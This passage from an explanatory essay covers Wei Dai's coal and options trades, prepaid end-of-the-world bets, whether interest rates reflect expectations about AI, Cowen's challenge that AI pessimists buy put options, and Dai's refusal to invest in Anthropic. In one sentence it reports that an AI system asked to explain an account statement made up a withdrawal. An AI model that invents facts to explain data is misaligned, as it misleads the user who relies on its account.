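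The company's profits had disappeared by then. Peabody (2022) reported net income of $409.5 million for the quarter that ended six weeks before the post. Peabody (2026) reported a loss of $90.6 million for the same quarter four years later, and in November Peabody (2026) reported a loss of $32.8 million for the third quarter. The company also cut its forecast for exports of metallurgical coal by 600,000 tons because Centurion, a mine in Queensland, was producing less than planned. Dai had told readers to study "execution risks" before buying, and a mine missing its targets during an energy crisis is one such risk. EconoTimes' *UBS Raises Peabody Energy to Buy With $22 Target After Share Weakness* (2026) reports that the bank UBS advised clients to buy the shares after they fell, with a target price of $22.

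### Coal as an AI hedge

The world economy has not begun to grow as it would in the soft takeoff Dai discusses in the postscript. World steel production, which Dai expected a takeoff to raise, fell in 2025. But data centers have raised demand for electricity, and the IEA projected in November 2026 that their use would double to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030.

That is still a small amount of coal. In an earlier projection, the agency expected gas and coal to supply over 40% of the growth in data-center demand to 2030, or roughly 200 terawatt-hours. Even if coal supplied all 200, power stations would burn less than 100 million extra tonnes a year (at about 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour), or around 1% of world coal demand.

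The effect is easier to see in the United States. Coal use there grew by around 10% in the first half of 2025 as electricity demand rose and gas became more expensive, according to the IEA's *Global coal demand to remain on a plateau in 2025 and 2026* (2025). Government policy also helped. In May 2025, for example, the Department of Energy ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to keep running just before it was due to close. Data centers are one reason electricity demand grew, but their effect on coal use is hard to separate from the effects of gas prices and policy. The recovery may be brief, since the IEA expects US coal demand to fall by 7% in 2026.

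Coal investors did not gain steadily from any of this. Just after the half-year in which US coal use jumped, Peabody's shares were at $15.60, down 32% in twelve months. They later more than doubled, then fell again. Coal could still pay off as a hedge for a soft takeoff if growth became much faster, but so far investors have mostly been exposed to gas prices, Chinese stockpiles and trouble at particular mines.

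Dai later suggested a different hedge. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, his thread of brief LessWrong posts, he proposed call options on the S&P 500, which gain value when the index rises. His example cost $78 and would pay $10,000 if the index reached 20,000 by December 2029. If the index stayed below 10,000, the buyer would lose the $78. This bet is much closer to the postscript's subject because it pays only if the stock market as a whole rises enormously, whatever happens to coal.

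### Six years of trading

In February 2026, six years after his coronavirus puts, Dai reviewed his whole trading record and estimated that his portfolio had grown to about nine times its starting size. The S&P 500 had grown to 2.27 times its starting level over the same period. The puts accounted for Dai's first doubling. Without it, his portfolio would have grown to about 4.5 times its starting size, or about 28% a year, compared with about 15% for the index.

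The review doesn't separate the coal shares from his other trades. In his answer to gwern, he had said that nothing since could match the opportunities of 2020 and 2021, when stimulus checks "drove the markets totally wild". Much of the gain therefore probably came before the coal bet, and his overall record could be excellent even if the coal result was disappointing.

Dai called his figures very rough because his trades were scattered over many accounts and it was hard to remove the effects of taxes and other income and expenses. He also accepted that luck was hard to rule out without a log of his trades, which would show how much risk he had taken. The level of risk matters because he had used options and borrowed money, and in a market that more than doubled, an investor can beat the index simply by borrowing to own more of it.

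A reader asked Dai for his portfolio's beta, which measures how strongly it moves with the market, and its Sharpe ratio, which compares its return above the risk-free rate with how much it fluctuates. Dai liked the idea and planned to calculate both from his more than 1,000 monthly statements. He started with two consecutive months from one of his main accounts, whose value had dropped by 20%. Neither he nor two AI systems could work out why from a statement of over 70 pages, and one system made up a withdrawal to explain it. He decided the exercise was more trouble than it was worth, so he still hasn't produced the complete record that Meadows asked for in 2020.

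After the puts, Dai had traded more or less full time for a couple of years, then gradually cut back. He thought the markets had become more efficient, perhaps because amateur investors had lost or spent their stimulus money. His success had also made his portfolio too large for him to trade enough shares or options in small companies without moving the price against himself.

Another reader wondered whether the time had been well spent, since Dai hadn't particularly needed the money and could have made more by investing in AI (he had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic). Dai thought it had been worthwhile. He had learned how far to trust his own judgment, and he had enjoyed trading about as much as computer games. The money had also let his family move halfway across the country, away from the "political dysfunction" where they had lived, to a nicer house and a better school, with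 almost no stress. He expected that, with some warning, they could buy their way out of most other kinds of trouble too.

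## Betting on AI pessimism, 2017 to 2026

Dai's postscript treated AI as a source of economic growth, and coal as a way to share in it. Many people on LessWrong instead feared that AI would kill everyone, and some economists wanted them to bet money on it. Dagon had pointed out that the winner of a bet needs someone left to pay, but if AI killed everyone, the winner would not be alive to collect either.

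### Prepaid bets on the end of the world

The economist Bryan Caplan got round this by paying first. In 2017 he gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the terms. He wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, or if a person deliberately uses an obedient AI to destroy the world. Caplan had never lost a public bet, and Yudkowsky said he hoped to use that record to keep the world from ending.

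In practice, the bet was a loan to Yudkowsky. A debt that doubles in 13 years grows by about 5.5% a year, on top of inflation. Caplan also saw the bet as a loan, and mainly as a prediction that he couldn't earn 5.5% above inflation elsewhere.

Nobody else took up the offer for nine years. Then Caplan (2026) announced in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he had paid $250 to Greg Colbourn, who will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. The debt doubles in less than four years, which is an interest rate of at least 19% a year above inflation. Colbourn had already made a larger bet on similar terms, which Grilo (2024) describes in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. Vasco Grilo gave 10,000 euros to the campaign group PauseAI, and Colbourn owes 20,000 euros plus inflation if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027.

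The odds implied by a loan repaid at double depend heavily on its length. Without discounting, they are even. If the borrower discounts future money at 5% a year, the $200 due in 13 years under the 2017 bet is worth $106 today, so borrowing $100 on those terms is better than not betting for anyone who thinks the world has more than about a 6% chance of ending in time. Under the 2026 terms, the $500 due in four years is worth $411 today, so a borrower who receives $250 needs to put the chance at 39% or more.

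That calculation assumes the borrower's only alternative is to do nothing. A bank loan at 3% above inflation would turn a $100 debt into $147 over 13 years, and extinction would cancel it just as it would cancel the debt to Caplan. The bank loan is therefore the better deal whether the borrower puts the chance of extinction at 1% or 90%. If cheaper credit is available, a pessimist's decision to accept or refuse Caplan's terms gives almost no evidence of what they believe.

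A commenter made this objection to the Grilo bet, estimating that Colbourn could borrow 10,000 euros elsewhere and repay about 15,000. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at around 10%, but the rate might rise. He put the chance that he would never have to repay Grilo at about 50%, high enough to justify the terms if he had no better source of money. But he also said that his main motive was to show that he meant what he said, and he hoped the publicity would persuade others to take the danger seriously. So he was paying for both a loan and publicity, and we can't tell from the price how much he paid for each.

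Grilo, the lender, also risks never being repaid if Colbourn spends everything he has. Colbourn could set aside 20,000 euros as a guarantee, but he could instead give half of that to PauseAI himself and keep the rest.

Caplan said in 2026 that he had never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their final years. He is right that someone who expects the world to end soon has a reason to save less and borrow more. But someone who puts the chance at 50% also sees a 50% chance of having to repay the debt, and banks lend against income and property, whatever the borrower believes. Caplan would also never hear about pessimists who take a 30-year mortgage instead of paying cash for a house, which is much the same bet as Yudkowsky's, probably at a better rate.

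### What interest rates should look like

In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied the same reasoning to the whole bond market in their essay *AGI and the EMH*. If investors expected AI either to kill everyone or to make everyone rich, they would have less reason to save. Lenders would then have less money to offer, and real interest rates (rates minus expected inflation) would rise.

Their formula is a standard one in economics:

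r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the economic growth rate. ρ measures how heavily people discount the future, including for the chance that they won't be alive to see it. σ measures how much people want to keep their consumption steady over time. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%. If AI raised growth to 30% and everyone knew it was coming, the rate would be 31%. The risk of extinction raises ρ, so an extra 5% chance of dying each year would add about five percentage points to the interest rate.

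Nobody knows when such an AI will arrive, so the three authors also ran a version with probabilities. They smoothed a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra into a 2% chance of arrival each year until 2030, rising to 4% from 2037. They assumed that the AI would have a 15% chance of causing extinction and would otherwise bring growth of 30% a year. The model gave a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9%, against 2.8% if transformative AI never arrived. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%.

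Chow and colleagues concluded that either such an AI was a long way off or the bond market was badly wrong. If the market was wrong, someone who expected it soon could make a fortune by shorting government bonds, because bond prices fall when interest rates rise. They estimated that a rise of three percentage points in long-term rates would cut the value of US government debt by about $1 trillion. At least one prominent pessimist, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, had written that he was, or had been, short 30-year government bonds.

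However, a short seller of bonds profits whether investors come to expect extinction or abundance, so the trade is not really a bet on AI going badly. Raising the chance that the AI would be hostile from 0% to 100% increased the predicted interest rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, and the rate alone does not distinguish between the two expectations.

### Why nobody may correct the error

A commenter on an appendix by Chow and colleagues doubted that anyone had a reason to get interest rates right. A trader who finds a cheap share can buy it for a client and earn a fee. But no client pays a trader to find out whether the world has a 1% or a 10% chance of ending in order to stop investing and spend the money.

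Even a bond trader who did work it out and was right about AI would gain from shorting bonds only if millions of savers changed their minds while she still had years left to spend the money. If savers ignore the danger until the last day, interest rates don't move and she dies without making a profit. If AI makes everyone extremely rich, her profit arrives when she hardly needs it. She could spend her own savings now, but one rich person's spending has no visible effect on a bond market worth many trillions of dollars. The mispricing would then be inexploitable, like the house prices in Boomville.

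The essay partly anticipated this objection. It argued that the market would fail to correct only if AI took over very suddenly, and that skilled traders would probably notice before then. It also pointed out that the gain from borrowing doesn't depend on anyone else recognizing the risk. Someone who thinks humanity has a 50% chance of dying next year, and who can borrow $10 at zero interest, expects to repay only $5. This works like Yudkowsky's bet, and it seems a sounder way to act on the belief than shorting bonds. But borrowing moves interest rates only if a great many people do it, so low rates are weak evidence about what the best-informed investors think.

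### Real rates since 2022

By August 2026 the US 30-year real rate had risen to around 3%, close to an 18-year high, according to Robertson's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026). That month the Treasury sold inflation-linked 30-year bonds at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest at such an auction since October 2001 (TipsWatch, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, 2026). The 10-year real rate, which had also ended 2022 at 1.6%, was 2.92% on 16 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026).

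The short sellers were right that long-term real rates would rise. The fund that Chow and colleagues suggested shorting loses roughly 20% of its value for each percentage point of increase, so a 1.4-point rise would have cut its price by about 27%. A short seller also has to pay the fund's dividends to the lender of the shares, which reduces the profit.

The causes of the rise make it weaker evidence for the theory. Robertson reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, more than double their total for all of 2025, while the US government was running a deficit of about 6% of GDP. Investors wanted higher returns before they would buy so many bonds. The formula concerns people who save less because they expect to be rich or dead, but companies borrowing to build data centers can push up rates even if nobody expects either outcome.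 The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) concludes that data-center investment raises rates but that weaker housing investment has offset the effect for now.

Some investors do think interest rates reflect expectations of growth. Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank told Reuters that the bond market might be "sniffing out" a productivity boom (Yasmin, 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*). In October, when the bonds of the data-center company CoreWeave fell below 80 cents on the dollar, the ordinary 10-year Treasury yield dropped by 0.09 percentage points in a day, even though inflation had come in high. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) attributed the drop to worries that the AI boom would slow. This suggests that AI now affects interest rates, but through ordinary investment and growth.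 Real rates had also risen by two percentage points in 2022, more than they have moved since, and Chow and colleagues attributed that rise mostly to inflation, war and central banks.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US bond yields around the releases of major AI models, to isolate news about AI itself. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led users of the forecasting site Metaculus to expect general AI sooner.

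Falling yields are the opposite of what the formula predicts if progress in AI makes extinction or very fast growth more likely. On the simplest reading, each release made investors expect slightly slower growth in consumption, or made an extreme outcome seem less likely. However, according to Andrews and Farboodi, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) shows that yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of models that anyone can download.

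Two other explanations are consistent with investors being optimistic about AI. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, in which growth jumps from 2% to 11% a year and the risk-free interest rate falls almost to zero. The rate can fall if the gains go to owners of risky assets, while buyers of safe bonds expect to have less to live on and so save more. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that faster growth makes government debt safer because tax revenue rises with the economy while most spending doesn't. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US debt and could lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points.

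Andrews and Farboodi say their data can't settle which explanation is right. If either optimistic explanation is right, someone could correctly predict the arrival of powerful AI, short government bonds because of it, and lose money. Halperin, who co-wrote the 2023 essay, was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March.

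### Cowen's challenge

Tyler Cowen, an economist who writes for the blog Marginal Revolution, thinks AI pessimists should short the stock market. He collected ten excuses he heard from those who didn't, including "I don't know when the world is going to end" and "Why should I have to gamble?" He replied to the latter that, given their views, the trade would be a hedge.

Cowen restated the challenge in August 2026, in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics*, after an objection from the writer Tom Chivers. Chivers thought shorting shares was a terrible idea because his median expectation was that AI would boost the economy enormously. He also saw a real chance that AI would kill everyone, which would make shorting pointless. Cowen answered that a pessimist could keep all their shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that pay only in a severe crash. He argued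 that most bad scenarios include a visible catastrophe that would let the owner cash in the puts "well before everyone dies". He suspected that pessimists didn't buy them because, deep down, they didn't believe things would get that bad.

Cowen's version is much better than shorting the index, because the most the owner can lose is the cost of the puts. Whether the puts are worth buying depends on how long the crash takes to come. Dai's coronavirus puts, which returned about ten times his stake, covered an event he expected within weeks. Someone who buys $10,000 of puts a year and waits ten years for the crash spends $100,000. If only the last year's puts pay off, and they do as well as Dai's, the owner breaks even. A pessimist who expects a crash within two or three years has a much stronger reason to buy.

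A bet on a crash also pays off only if the crash comes. Many pessimists think the danger lies in a race between highly profitable companies, in which case share prices could keep rising until people lose control of AI. According to Robertson, share prices were at record highs in August 2026 despite the rise in real interest rates. Dai later proposed hedging with call options, which pay off if share prices soar rather than crash.

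Puts may also pay off when the danger from AI is receding. The scare in October 2026 began with doubts about whether data centers would earn enough to cover their costs. Yardeni cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that the operators need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 and are on course for $3.6 trillion. If the boom collapsed for that reason, puts on the stock market would do very well, but AI development would probably slow down, which is what many pessimists want. Pessimists who held puts might get nothing if AI kept improving and became more dangerous.

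Cowen's inference about what people really believe is therefore fair only for some of them. Someone who says that AI will probably cause a visible disaster and a market crash within a few years should be able to explain why they own no puts. Chivers's views give him no reason to buy puts, because he expects either a boom or a disaster that leaves no one to collect.

Some pessimists have suggested betting on government action instead, such as a US moratorium on new data centers. If the moratorium passes, a pessimist who bet on it wins money and expects to live longer to use it. If the moratorium fails, they lose money that they expect to have less time to spend. This solves the problem of useless winnings, but the bet pays when politicians respond well, so it is a bet on civilizational adequacy. It also gives the other bettor a small financial reason to oppose the moratorium.

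### Owning the companies

The simplest way to profit from an early belief in powerful AI was to buy shares in the companies building it. Cowen gives pessimists little credit for this, because a person can be wrong about AI and still earn a normal return on shares. Buying the shares also raises a moral problem that puts and government bonds don't, because a pessimist who invests in an AI developer might be helping to fund the thing they fear.

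In his February 2026 review, Dai listed among his near misses an investment in Anthropic that would have returned 350 times his money. He had turned it down because of moral qualms. He was pessimistic about AI safety and wanted AI development to pause or stop. He thought investing in other companies scaling up AI would have raised similar problems.

The size of the problem depends partly on how the investor buys shares. Someone who buys Nvidia shares on the stock exchange pays the previous owner, and the company receives nothing. When a private company such as Anthropic sells new shares, it can spend the money on computers and researchers. Dai's refusal to invest could still have made little difference to Anthropic if another investor took his place. But owning the shares would have given him a reason to hope the company grew quickly, and perhaps to judge its risks more kindly.

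A reader asked whether he regretted the decision, since he could have done a lot of good with 350 times the money. This is the argument for "earning to give", which means making as much money as possible in order to donate it. A stake of $10,000 would have become $3.5 million. On this view, giving Anthropic an extra $10,000 does little harm compared with the good that $3.5 million could do for AI safety, especially if someone else would have supplied the $10,000 anyway. The shares also pay off when AI is advancing fast and safety work is most urgent.

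Dai said he didn't regret it. He found it hard to identify people or projects he could fund with any confidence that they wouldn't do more harm than good, and he had often regretted directing resources to others in the past. He wrote that well-meaning people often make things worse, and gave Anthropic as an example. He thought the donations would have to be at least clearly beneficial on balance to justify the investment.

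He also mentioned the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. When MIRI was trying to build a safe AI, Dai thought it should be campaigning for a pause. Now that it does campaign for one, he worries that it concentrates too much on the danger of AI with the wrong goals and is too sure of its case. He fears that if giving AI the right goals turned out to be easy, there would be a backlash that made the other risks harder to deal with.

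If Dai can't tell whether a donation would help or harm, making it 350 times larger doesn't resolve that uncertainty. His answer is a less convincing reason for giving up the money, because he could have kept it until he found something he trusted, or spent it on his own projects. The moral objection to funding Anthropic doesn't depend on what he would have done with the profits. Dai passed up one of the most profitable AI investments on offer because he took the danger seriously, which also weakens Cowen's suggestion that people's investments reveal what they believe.
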